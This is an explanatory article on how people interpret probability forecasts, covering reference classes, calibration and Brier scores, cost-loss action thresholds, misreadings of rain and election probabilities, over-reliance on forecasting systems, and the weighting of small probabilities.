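# How people misread probability forecasts and over-rely on the systems that make them

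## What does a probability forecast say, and what does it take to use one well?

A probability forecast gives the chance that a defined event will happen within a stated time. Such forecasts have appeared in American mass media since 1965, when weather reports first gave percentages for rain. Doctors quote the chance of a drug's side effects, insurers use the chance of death, and parole boards use the chance that a prisoner will commit another crime.

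Algorithms now produce many of these numbers. Meyer (2024), in *Doing AI*, describes systems that advise on bail, child welfare, medical diagnosis, credit and investment. However, one review of clinical settings found that practitioners used such support in only 34.2% of the events where they could have. Policymakers may also start to use these systems. In June 2026, a panel at Harvard Kennedy School (2026) discussed what policymakers should do with AI systems whose forecasts of world events approach those of the best human forecasters.

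To use a forecast well, people have to understand what the number means and give it as much weight as the forecaster's record supports. They can do either one perfectly and still fail at the other.

### The event, the time and the reference class

A short rain forecast leaves a lot unstated. Marsh (2007), in *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?*, explains that when the US National Weather Service forecasts a 30% chance of showers on Tuesday, it means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch of rain will fall at one particular point between 7 am and 7 pm Eastern Standard Time. Each place and period has its own probability. On one map for a single twelve-hour period, the forecaster gave Bowling Green 20% and Louisville, in the same state, 41%. The percentage doesn't measure how hard or how long it will rain.

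With the event defined, the 30% still needs a reference class, the set of cases it is a percentage of, since there will be only one Tuesday. *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) describes the class for rain as days with weather like today's. A 30% chance means that 3 out of 10 such days are followed by a day with at least a minimum amount of rain.

Forecasters often don't say which class of events a probability refers to, so listeners supply their own. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who warned patients that Prozac, an antidepressant, carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. Neither side noticed the misunderstanding until the psychiatrist changed the wording and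 asked patients how they had understood the original.

Even a forecaster who names the class has had to choose it. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, consider the chance that a woman named Alice will die within twelve months. An insurer could estimate this from the death rate among 65-year-old women with high blood pressure. It could also take account of Alice's weight, job, marital status and vaccinations, and each choice would generally give a different figure. Using everything known about Alice doesn't solve the problem, because the class would then contain too few people to estimate a rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *On Individual Risk* (2014) concludes that it has no unambiguous solution, although people can make reasonable choices and defend them. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*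 (2026) denies that it is a real problem. On either view, the practical advice for someone using a forecast is to ask what class the number came from and whether their own case belongs there, since a flood probability for the average house in a town, for example, is a poor guide for a house on the riverbank.

### Why one outcome cannot settle a 30% forecast

Rain after a 30% forecast doesn't show that the forecast was wrong, because it should rain after about three in ten forecasts of 30%. A dry day doesn't show that the forecast was right, either. A single outcome can prove a forecast wrong only if the forecast was 0% or 100%.

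More data would not solve this problem. Roth and colleagues imagine two worlds. In one, every day has a 50% chance of rain. In the other, God picked half of all days at random before time began and made rain certain on those and impossible on the rest. Nobody could tell from a record of wet and dry days which world they were in, so nobody can measure the probability for a single day.

A model's probabilities can be tested against averages over many cases. If a model implies rain on 30% of a thousand cloudy days and it rained on 500 of them, the model is wrong. Roth and colleagues use this kind of test to bring conflicting models into agreement. When two models disagree substantially about many cases, there is a large group of cases for which they also predict different average outcomes. Comparing those predictions with the actual average shows that at least one model is wrong. Correcting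 that model makes it more accurate, and after a limited number of rounds the two models agree on almost all cases, though both may still be some way from the truth.

People still judge forecasters by single outcomes. In *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, Collins and Mandel (2019) asked 258 American and Canadian adults to imagine a financial adviser who rated a stock's chance of a substantial rise as low (about 20%, or "unlikely") or high (about 70%, or "likely"). After learning what the stock did, participants rated the adviser's credibility at an average of 6.97 when the likelier outcome occurred and 3.92 when it did not. Some loss of credibility is reasonable, since a surprising outcome is weak evidence against a forecaster and the participants had no other record to consider. But a perfectly calibrated forecaster would lose as much credibility after three in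 ten forecasts of 70%.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Judging a forecaster therefore takes a set of forecasts, and the two properties that matter most are calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. Giving every event the average rate provides no resolution. The Brier score combines both properties. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

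The table shows three forecasters' probabilities of rain for each of five days. It rains only on Monday.

| Forecaster | Mon (rain) | Tue (dry) | Wed (dry) | Thu (dry) | Fri (dry) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.16 |
| Ben | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.10 |
| Carla | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.20 |

Ben's gaps are 0.5 on Monday, 0.5 on Tuesday and zero after that. Their squares add up to 0.5, and dividing by five gives 0.10. Anna is perfectly calibrated, because it rained on one day in five, but she has no resolution, because her forecasts don't distinguish the rainy day from the dry ones. Ben is calibrated too, and he also picked out the two days worth worrying about. Carla picked out the same two days, so her resolution equals Ben's. But she is poorly calibrated, because half of the days she called certain stayed dry. This error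 is large enough to make her score worse than Anna's, even though Anna knew only the average.

The score splits exactly along these lines, as the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the weather. It is the average rate of rain times one minus that rate, here 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, which is also Anna's score. Resolution is the squared distance between the rain frequency in each group of days with the same forecast and the overall 20%, averaged over all the days. Ben's two groups had rain frequencies of 50% and 0%, so his resolution is (2 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.04) / 5 = 0.06. Subtracting that from 0.16 gives his score of 0.10. Carla has the same resolution, but adding her calibration error of (2 × 0.25) / 5 = 0.10 brings her score to 0.20.

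Five days would be far too few to judge a real forecaster. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who devised the score at the US Weather Bureau, tabulated 85 rain forecasts. Rain followed only half of those between 80% and 100%, and 7% of those below 20%. The forecasts had resolution but overstated the chance of rain at the top of the scale. A user who knew this record could have treated "80% or more" as an even chance and still profited from the forecasts. No such correction would help with Anna's. (Brier's own formula added the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, and its values are twice those of the version in use today.)

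Carla's error is common. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells. Their early judgments were right about 70% of the time when sorted into yes and no, yet almost half of the probabilities they gave were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher.

A low Brier score can also make a forecaster look better than they are. If an event happens on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who always gives it a zero chance scores 0.01, which looks excellent even though the forecasts are useless. The World Meteorological Organization's WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research warns of this and distinguishes a forecast's quality from its value. Its example of high quality with little value is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season.

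### When to act

Value depends on what the user can do and what that costs. Suppose that protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, and that the event has probability p. Someone who protects pays C for certain. Someone who does not will lose L with probability p and nothing otherwise, an average of p × L. Protection is cheaper on average when C is less than p × L, which gives the rule

act when p > C / L

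The ratio C / L is the action threshold. Roulston and Smith (2004) calculate it for Aesop's villagers in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If six people each lose an hour's work worth $10 to run up the hill, responding costs them $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. The threshold is 10%, so the boy should call for help even when he thinks a wolf is quite unlikely, and as many as nine in ten of his calls could be false alarms. On these figures, the villagers in the fable are wrong to stop coming after two or three.

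A yes-or-no warning has a built-in probability threshold, and no single threshold suits everyone. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used 60% for its early warnings of severe weather, although protection often costs little compared with the damage. They show that a high threshold can still make sense if false alarms lead people to ignore later warnings. A forecaster who gives a probability doesn't have to choose a threshold, and each user can apply one that fits. Collins and Mandel likewise want experts to separate forecasts from advice, using numbers for the forecast and reasoned arguments for the advice.

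A forecaster's overall score is an imperfect guide for any one user because users act at different thresholds. *One Curve, Different Weights* (2026) shows that the Brier score in effect averages over all thresholds equally, so a threshold of 90% counts as much as one of 5%. A fruit grower who protects against frost when its probability reaches 5% gains nothing from a forecaster's ability to tell 85% from 95%. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) evaluates weather forecasts by the costs of the decisions that follow from them, and by how closely those costs match what a user of the forecast would have expected.

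One limit of the rule is that it minimises only average losses. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, models a month of daily warnings for a hazard that occurs about one day in thirty, with a cost-loss ratio of one tenth, which is typical for users of weather warnings. Average losses were lowest when false alarms came on 8% of the uneventful days. Losses in the worst months were lowest when that rate was 23%. Anyone who would be ruined by a single disaster therefore has reason to act at probabilities somewhat below C / L.

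### Misreading and misplaced reliance

A shop owner beside a river can put up flood barriers for 10,000, which would prevent 100,000 of damage in a flood. If the owner cares only about the average bill, the barriers are worth putting up when the chance of a flood is above 10%.

One week the forecast gives a 15% chance of flooding. It is correct in the only sense it can be, because floods follow 15% of such forecasts. The owner misreads 15% as "no" and leaves the barriers in the shed. Going without them costs 15,000 on average, while putting them up costs 10,000, so the misreading costs the owner an average of 5,000.

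Now suppose the forecast is again 15%, but floods follow only 5% of such forecasts. The owner understands the number correctly, accepts it, and spends 10,000 on barriers when going without them would have cost 5,000 on average. The loss is again 5,000, this time because of misplaced reliance on the forecast.

The wrong decision costs, on average, L times the distance between the true rate and the threshold, C / L. An error that doesn't change the decision costs nothing, so this owner could mistake 40% for 70% without harm. Taking a correct 60% to mean "no" would cost the owner 50,000 on average.

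Clearer wording may correct a misreading but not misplaced reliance, because to judge how far to rely on the forecast, the owner needs a record of how often floods followed earlier forecasts of 15%. The two errors can also cancel out, as when an owner dismisses the inflated 15% as "no" and makes the right choice by luck. An experiment that records only whether people protected themselves therefore cannot show whether they understood the forecast or believed it.

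Over-reliance means giving a system's output more weight than its accuracy warrants. Under-reliance means giving it less, as the shop owner would by discounting a well-calibrated 15% because the event forecast last month didn't happen. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) traces both ideas to Parasuraman and Riley, who called them misuse and disuse in 1997. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's output instead of checking it against other information. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), it can lead people to act on a system's bad advice and to overlook problems the system failed to flag.

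Many researchers use narrower definitions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 studies, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. These definitions suit a system that outputs "cancer" or "no cancer". But a single 15% flood forecast is neither correct nor incorrect, so over-reliance on it can be detected only by checking many such forecasts against what happened. The review also distinguishes reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is an attitude. For example, an official who doubts a risk score may follow it anyway because checking the file would take all afternoon.

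## How do people misread moderate probabilities such as 30% or 85%?

Someone who hears that there is a 30% chance of rain may think it will rain for 30% of the day. Someone who reads that a candidate has an 85% chance of winning may expect the candidate to get 85% of the vote, or conclude that the candidate will win. Researchers have measured all of these mistakes, but their estimates of how common each one is depend a good deal on how they asked people about the forecasts.

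### A share of the day or the area

Murphy, Lichtenstein and colleagues (1980), in *Misinterpretations of precipitation probability forecasts*, asked 79 residents of Eugene, Oregon, most of them college students, what a 30% precipitation forecast meant. Gigerenzer and colleagues report that 56% of the students thought it meant a 30% chance of rain somewhere in the area, while 39% chose the correct answer, a 30% chance of rain at any one point in the area. Another 3% thought it meant rain for 30% of the time, and 3% thought it meant rain over 30% of the area.

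The two popular answers can differ widely. Suppose a forecaster thinks a storm has a 60% chance of arriving and would wet half of the area. The chance of rain somewhere in the area is then 60%, but the chance at any one house is 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%. Someone who took a published 30% as the chance of rain somewhere in the area would think rain at their own house less likely than it is. Still, nearly everyone in Eugene knew that the day might stay dry. Murphy's team concluded that people understood the probability but not which event it referred to. Residents misread traditional forecasts, which had no percentages, about as often. Murphy and colleagues reasoned that leaving out the probabilities would not help if the event is what confuses people.

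Gigerenzer's team found much more serious confusion when they questioned 750 people in public places in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York in the autumn of 2002. Participants chose the best and worst of three meanings for a 30% chance of rain tomorrow: rain for 30% of the time, rain in 30% of the region, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers correctly chose the last meaning. In the European cities only a fifth to a third did, and the most common answer was 30% of the time. Europeans also chose the correct meaning as the worst more often than either of the others. Asked to explain the forecast in their own words, several people in New York and Berlin said that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

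Experience with rain probabilities made only a small difference to how well people understood them. Dutch media had reported them since 1975 and Greek mass media did not report them, yet European cities with more exposure did not consistently have more correct answers. Among individuals, the correlation between the share of their lives spent with these forecasts and choosing the right answer was only 0.2. The Dutch weather institute's website may have added to the confusion by describing a 10–30% chance as rain "almost nowhere" and a 70–90% chance as rain in almost all regions, as if the probability were the share of the area that will get rain.

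Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, studied how people interpret rain forecasts. The university's *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009) reports that only about half the population knows what a 20% chance of rain means, and that many people think it means rain over 20% of the area or for 20% of the time. But Joslyn's participants were more than 450 undergraduates in the Pacific Northwest (USA Today, 2009), so her evidence doesn't cover the whole population.

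Part of the disagreement comes from the answer options that researchers offered. Gigerenzer's team noted that the two popular answers in Eugene were longer and more carefully explained than the other two. Juanchich and Sirota (2018), in *Not as gloomy as we thought*, suspected that people avoided "30% of the days like tomorrow" because the phrase is awkward. They asked 92 Americans to rate several meanings of a 30% chance of rain. Participants rated the days answer lowest for clarity, usefulness and correctness, and 34% gave it the lowest possible mark for comprehensibility. An earlier American survey that they describe, by Morss and colleagues, also suggests that the answer options matter. Respondents answered the question twice, with slightly different options each time, and 29% were right the first time, 19% the second time and only 7% both times.

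Juanchich and Sirota then replaced the awkward days wording with rain falling "according to 30% of the ensemble of tomorrow's forecasts", meaning the set of computer simulations behind the forecast. Of 114 Americans, 59% chose this answer. Excluding people who wrote their own answer, the figure was 67%, compared with 53% in an earlier survey that used the days wording with the same kind of online participants. Some participants may have chosen the right answer for the wrong reason, however. In a pilot study, 29% of people thought the new wording referred to a number of forecasters, and the main study did not offer "30% of forecasters" as a separate wrong answer.

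A second question in the same study, which asked what the forecast implied, avoids most of this difficulty. 73% of participants recognised that it might not rain at all, while 24.5% thought rain was certain and only its place or duration was in doubt. The second figure is probably the best single estimate of how many Americans make this mistake, although the participants were younger and better educated than the population. The question also separates this mistake from the one common in Eugene, confusing "here" with "somewhere nearby", which matters less because people who make it still know that the day might be dry.

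Misreading a forecast as certain rain may not change what people do. Gigerenzer's team asked at what probability people would take an umbrella on an hour's errand. The average answer was 55.9% among those who thought the forecast gave the share of days with rain, 53.5% among those who thought it gave the share of the time and 50.6% among those who thought it gave the share of the region. These thresholds are so close that the groups would usually do the same thing. The misreading could do more harm in other decisions. Juanchich and Sirota give the example of a farmer who takes a 20% chance to mean certain rain, puts off the harvest and loses part of the crop.

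### A share of the vote

With elections, people can understand the event and still mistake what the percentage measures. Forecasters combine polls into an expected share of the vote, and many then convert it into a chance of winning. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the conversion in a two-candidate race is

chance of winning = Φ((expected share − 50) / standard deviation)

The standard deviation measures the typical size of the forecast's error, in percentage points. Φ(z) is the proportion of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average. If a candidate's expected share is 52% and the standard deviation is 2 points, then (52 − 50) / 2 = 1, and Φ(1) is 0.84, so the candidate has an 84% chance of winning. The candidate loses only if the forecast is too high by more than 2 points, which happens 16% of the time.

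The table shows the chance of winning for other combinations.

| Expected share of the vote | Standard deviation of 1 point | 2 points | 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 84% | 69% | 60% |
| 52% | 98% | 84% | 69% |
| 55% | over 99.9% | 99% | 89% |

An 84% chance of winning can describe a candidate expected to get 51% of the vote or one expected to get 52%, and readers can't tell which without knowing the standard deviation. In the 52% case, the standard deviation is 2 points. Pollsters usually give a margin of error of about two standard deviations, so a journalist might report 52%, plus or minus 4, and call the race a tie even though the candidate has an 84% chance of winning.

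Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, tested how people interpret forecasts of vote share and of the chance of winning. They described an imaginary US Senate race to 4,151 members of a survey panel and told them that one candidate shared most of their views. Some saw that candidate's expected share of the vote, which ranged from 45% to 55%. Others saw the corresponding chance of winning, from 13% to 87%, and the rest saw both. Everyone then estimated both the vote share and the chance of winning.

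| What participants saw | Average estimate of vote share | Average estimate of chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

Those who saw the 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, with 64.6% of the vote. By the formula above, those figures are consistent only if the standard deviation is about 13 points, which would make the polls nearly worthless. Some participants had copied the chance of winning into their estimate of the vote share. Among people who saw only the chance of winning, 8.6% gave a vote share within one point of it. Only 0.6% of those who saw just the vote share gave an answer that close to the corresponding chance of winning, so coincidence explains little of the 8.6%.

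A larger group, 38%, gave the same figure for both quantities. This overstates the confusion, because 17% of participants answered 50% to both questions, which is correct for a tied race. Without them, about a fifth gave matching figures, so probably between a tenth and a fifth of people confuse the two quantities.

The same people who expected a landslide also underestimated the chance of a win, putting it at 70% when the forecast was 87%. Hosts of the politics podcast at FiveThirtyEight, a website known for its election forecasts, seized on this when an early version of the paper appeared in 2018. Participants had underestimated the chance of victory in every format, and they came closest when the forecast stated that chance. In *Response to FiveThirtyEight's Podcast about our paper* (2018), Messing agreed that a win probability gives a slightly more accurate sense of who will win, but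 replied that the paper's claim was about confusion and that confused people can still give more accurate answers.

It is also unclear whether an answer of 70% is a misreading. Most forecasters had been too sure that Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, so a reader afterwards might understand a forecast of 87% and discount it. Westwood and his co-authors consider this explanation, but one of their results suggests that it is incomplete. People who saw both the chance of winning and the vote share gave chances even closer to 50% than people who saw only the chance of winning. Discounting alone would not produce that difference, but blending the two numbers would.

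The podcast hosts also asked how 55% of the vote with a 2-point margin of error could equal an 87% chance of winning, and here they had a point. A 2-point margin implies a standard deviation of about 1 point, which makes victory practically certain. The code in Messing's reply instead uses 4.5 points, the spread among individual polls. Participants who saw the vote share with its margin of error therefore did not receive quite the same forecast as those who saw 87%. This probably had little effect on the results, because people gave much the same answers whether or not they saw the margin of error. But readers who ignore the margin cannot work out how safe a lead is. This is a problem for the statistician Andrew Gelman and the political scientist Julia Azari, whom Messing quotes, because they propose reporting the vote share and margin of error instead of a chance of winning.

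### Do win probabilities keep people from voting?

Westwood and his co-authors argued that win probabilities may also lower turnout, and this claim caused most of the dispute. Their evidence comes mainly from a game with 1,171 participants. Each began with $15 and played five rounds, joining one of two teams in each. Participants gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost, and could pay $1 to vote for it. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw a vote share and a chance of winning, both drawn at random.

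People voted less as the chance of winning moved away from 50%. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance was 20 points from 50%, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect, but the shares stayed within ten points of 50%, so the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect.

These results do not show that misreading kept anyone from voting. Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, made no difference to the effect, and the effect remained when the researchers excluded people who had misremembered the forecast. Abstaining was also often the sensible choice. A win was worth $4 more than a loss and a vote cost $1, so voting paid only for someone with more than a 25% chance of casting the deciding vote. Participants who saw a 90% forecast and didn't vote had probably understood the situation.

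It is less clear whether real voters behave this way. In the survey experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote whichever forecast they saw, and the researchers describe the slight drop after more extreme win probabilities as exploratory. They reply that saying you will vote takes no effort, while going to the polls takes time, and that they designed their game to include a cost for voting. They also point to American surveys since 1952, in which people who expected one candidate to "win by quite a bit" were about 2.5% less likely to vote. These surveys support a link between low turnout and a race that looks decided, but they don't show that win probabilities caused many people to see a race that way. FiveThirtyEight's hosts noted that people usually see these numbers alongside headlines and commentary.

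Lower turnout would also have to affect one candidate's supporters more than the other's to change a result. In the game, the researchers found no sign that the favourite's supporters reacted differently from the underdog's. They argue that the imbalance came from the audience, because the websites that published win probabilities in 2016 had mainly left-leaning readers. The forecasts gave Clinton a 70–99% chance of winning, and she lost Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point each, so even a small effect on her supporters could have mattered there. But nobody has measured such an effect, and Messing accepts that the data do not conclusively show that forecasts affected turnout in 2016.

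### A yes or a no

After Donald Trump won in 2016, many people said the forecasters had been wrong. That treats a 70% forecast for Clinton and a 99% forecast as equally mistaken because both favored her. The Brier score, which here is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.49 for the first and 0.98 for the second, twice as bad. A forecaster whose audience looks only at which candidate was favored has little reason to say 70% when 99% sounds more impressive.

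People judge forecasts of margins in a similar way. Naborn and Bogard (2024), in *The Pick-the-Winner-Picker Heuristic*, told 164 people about two pundits. One predicted that Smith would win an election by 9 points, and the other that Jones would win by 1. Smith won by 3. The second pundit was closer, off by 4 points rather than 6, but participants preferred the first by a little over half a standard deviation.

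Judging a forecast by whether it picked the winner can be reasonable, since who wins an election usually matters more than the margin. Naborn and Bogard tested that explanation by asking 443 people to judge two imaginary sports fans who had predicted either the half-time or the full-time score. Participants' preference for the fan who had picked the right team was weaker for half-time predictions, when being ahead mattered less. People apparently judged forecasts on whatever seemed most important.

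Getting the most important part of one forecast right may not be the best guide to who will get the next one right. In a simulated tournament using professional forecasts of American football games, forecasters who had picked the last winner were about 4% less likely to pick the next winner than those who had come closer to the score. The difference is small, but it runs against people's usual preference for the forecaster who picked the winner.

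*People Care More About Being Right Than Avoiding Mistakes, New Study Finds* (INFORMS, 2026) describes a related study published in *Management Science*, a journal of INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. People who made or evaluated predictions valued a chance of being exactly right more than keeping errors small, and they often accepted a greater risk of large errors to get it. Most forecasting models instead minimise the average error, so a model can be better by its designers' standard and still look worse to its users.

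The wording of a forecast can change which outcome it seems to predict. "An 80% chance of rain" and "a 20% chance of dry weather" are the same forecast, but people tend to rate it as more accurate when it names the outcome that then happens. *Framing effect in evaluation of others' predictions* (2014) examines this effect. In an experiment by Collins and Mandel, imaginary financial advisers lost credibility when the less likely outcome occurred. When a stock rose, they lost more if they had called a rise "unlikely" than if they had given it "about a 20% chance". When the stock did not rise, "unlikely" earned them more credit, because it points more firmly to one outcome than the number does. At the higher probability, advisers were judged the same whether they said "likely" or "70%", which both point towards a rise.

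A forecast of 50% favors neither outcome, and that led to a different argument after the US presidential election of November 2024. The final forecasts gave Trump and Kamala Harris roughly equal chances. After Trump won all seven swing states, some critics complained that the forecasters had given up or had predicted a very close result.

But an election in which each candidate has an even chance can still end in a clear win. If each candidate's expected share is 50% and the standard deviation is 2 points, one of them still has a 32% chance of getting more than 52% and winning by over four points. A sweep of the swing states was not surprising either. If seven tied states were independent, like coin tosses, one candidate or the other would win them all only once in 64 elections. Polls tend to err in the same direction in many states at once, however, which makes a sweep far more likely. FiveThirtyEight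 had warned the week before that an ordinary polling error could give either candidate all seven. The critics who expected a tie had read a chance of winning as a margin, much as some of Westwood's participants had.

A 50% forecast is little help to anyone who wants to know who will win. If a win is scored as 1 and a loss as 0, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome is 0.25 whoever wins, so the result cannot count for or against the forecast.

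### Numeracy and the story beside the number

Forecasts often come with an explanation, which can influence readers more than the probability does. Dieckmann (2007) studied this in *Communicating Risk in Intelligence Forecasts*, using simulated intelligence reports about terrorist attacks that combined a summary of the evidence with a numerical probability. Participants found the reports more useful when they included numbers, but the summary affected their judgements of how likely an attack was more than the stated probability did.

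Dieckmann, Slovic and Peters (2009), in *The Use of Narrative Evidence and Explicit Likelihood by Decisionmakers*, found that people at all levels of numeracy could use a stated likelihood when it came alone. When a narrative accompanied it, more numerate people relied more on the likelihood, and less numerate people relied more on the narrative. With a narrative present, people also used the likelihood better when it was given as a percentage than as a frequency (such as 5 in 100) or a verbal phrase.

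Peters describes an experiment in which 58 people read three reports that put the probability of an attack at 1%, 5% and 10%. The worst case in each was 1,000 deaths and injuries and $50 million in damage. The less numerate participants thought an attack about equally likely whichever probability they read. How convincing they found the narrative affected their judgments more. These probabilities are lower than most in the rain and election studies, so the result may not fully apply to forecasts of 30% or 85%.

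A reader who doubts the analyst's number may reasonably rely on the narrative, since the evidence in it may be informative. But if the analyst has already used that evidence to reach 5%, a reader who raises the figure because the story is vivid counts the evidence twice. Education does not seem to be enough to prevent this, because 91% of the participants in Peters's example were graduate students, and the "less numerate" were less numerate only compared with the others.

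## Why are small probabilities sometimes exaggerated and sometimes ignored?

Many people will pay several times the average payoff for a 1% chance of a prize, yet many homeowners do nothing about a 1% chance of a flood each year. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) cites an official estimate that only 17% of the residents worst affected by Hurricane Harvey had flood insurance. Whether people give a small probability too much weight or too little seems to depend largely on how they learned of it and whether they have anything to compare it with.

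### Choices between gambles

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) made the best-known measurements of how people weigh small probabilities, in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. They showed 25 graduate students a series of gambles on a computer, such as a 1% chance of winning $200. The students chose between each gamble and each of seven sure amounts of money. They then chose between the gamble and a second set of seven amounts, spaced more closely, to narrow down how much the gamble was worth to them.

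Students gave a 1% chance of winning $200 a median value of $10, five times its average payoff of $2. They gave a 99% chance of winning $200 a median value of $188, which is $10 less than its average payoff of $198. With losses, most students paid extra to avoid a small chance of losing money but gambled when a loss was likely.

Tversky and Kahneman explained these choices by replacing each probability p with a decision weight, w(p):

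w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

The number g sets how far the weights depart from the probabilities, and the two are equal when g is 1. The median student had a g of 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a gain, p^g is 0.060 and the bottom of the fraction is 1.09, so the weight is 5.5%.

| Stated probability | Weight for gains | Weight for losses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
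| 10% | 18.6% | 17.0% |
| 30% | 31.8% | 32.8% |
| 50% | 42.1% | 45.4% |
| 90% | 71.2% | 77.5% |
| 99% | 91.2% | 94.5% |

This pattern is called probability weighting. People respond most to changes near the ends of the scale, where the impossible becomes possible or the likely becomes certain. Raising the chance of a gain from 0% to 10% adds 19 points to the weight people give that gain, and raising it from 90% to 100% adds 29. Raising it from 30% to 40% adds only 5.

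The weights describe people's choices, not how likely they believe an outcome is. The computer showed the students each gamble's probabilities and average payoff, so a student who valued a 1% chance of $200 at $10 could see that it was worth $2 on average. That student would presumably have said 1% if asked how likely the prize was. Overweighting a small probability therefore doesn't, by itself, show that someone misunderstands it.

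It can still change what people do with a forecast. The action threshold for the riverside shop owner's flood barriers was 10%. If the owner weighs losses as the median student did, a forecast of just over 4% already has a weight of 10%. (This ignores a separate part of the theory, about how people value amounts of money.) At a forecast of 5%, the owner would then spend 10,000 to avoid an average loss of 5,000, despite reading the forecast correctly. That might be sensible if a flood would put the shop out of business.

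The formula is much less reliable for very small probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman describe it as a reasonably good approximation between 5% and 95%, so a 1% chance, which it weights at 5.5%, is already outside that range. Their results at 1% were erratic. The median student valued a 1% chance of $400 at $12, only $2 more than the same chance of $200, and treated a 1% chance of losing $200 as equal to a sure loss of $3. The full theory implies that someone would pay about $69 for a one-in-a-million chance at $1 million, which has an average payoff of $1. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them.

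### Learning from experience

The students read their probabilities on a screen, but most people have no such figures for the risks they live with and judge them from what has happened so far. In experiments on this kind of learning, participants typically press buttons and see the payoffs. Chaudhry and colleagues cite several such studies, including one by Hertwig and colleagues in 2004, which found that people who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight.

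Part of the reason is that most people never experience a given rare event. Suppose a thousand homeowners each live for 30 years in houses with a 1% chance of a flood every year. The chance of 30 years without a flood is 0.99^30, or 74%, so about 740 of them never see one, and in their experience the risk looks like zero. The other 260 see at least one, a rate of 3.3% a year or more. The average across all thousand is still about 1% a year.

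People also give more weight to recent events. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a cycle in which people ignore a possible disaster, pay close attention to it after it happens, and go back to ignoring it when some time has passed without another. Others make the opposite mistake and think a flood makes another one less likely for a while. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues (2002), in *High Stakes Decision Making*, report that residents of flood plains often say this after a "100-year flood", although the chance of another flood that large the next year is still 1% if floods in different years are independent.

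Even people who protect themselves can learn the wrong lesson. In an earthquake simulation that Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues describe, participants whose protection worked thought there was no damage because earthquakes were fairly harmless, and they invested too little in protection. Participants whose protection didn't work thought they hadn't bought enough, and they invested too much.

A forecast gives people a probability that their own experience is too short to show. But several studies that Chaudhry and colleagues review found that people who receive the same forecast again and again begin to ignore the stated probability and rely on what they have seen happen afterward. Someone who gets a correct 1% warning every week has a 59% chance of seeing nothing happen for a year.

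### Risks treated as zero

Some people ignore small risks even when they have no experience of them. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which many participants bid nothing for insurance or a warranty, apparently because they thought the chance of a loss was too small to be worth any protection. This contradicts the weighting function, which implies that people will pay more than the average loss to avoid a small risk.

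One explanation is that people have a personal cutoff and treat any probability below it as zero. Unlike an action threshold, the cutoff doesn't depend on what protection costs or how much it would save. Suppose the shop owner could also move the most valuable stock upstairs, which costs 200 and prevents a loss of 100,000, so the action threshold is 0.2%. An owner who ignores every forecast below 1% would do nothing at 0.8%, saving 200 but losing 800 on average.

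Having a cutoff can be sensible, because nobody has time to consider every one-in-a-million risk and ignoring most of them does very little harm. But when the possible loss is very large, or protecting against it takes very little money or effort, even a small probability can justify action.

People may also not consider the probability at all. Kunreuther, Meyer and colleagues cite a study of risky managerial decisions in which only 22% of participants asked for information about probabilities. Another group received precise probabilities, but fewer than 20% of them used the word "probability" when explaining their thinking.

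Inattention to probability can also make people overreact. According to *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, people who focus on a dreadful outcome may pay almost as much to remove a small risk of it as to remove a risk 20 times larger. Someone who would pay $50 to remove either a 1 in 1,000 or a 1 in 20,000 risk of the same disease is paying 20 times as much per unit of risk in the second case. Exaggerating and ignoring small probabilities can thus have the same cause. People who don't respond to the size of a probability will do too much about a small risk that frightens them and too little about one that doesn't.

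### Telling small probabilities apart

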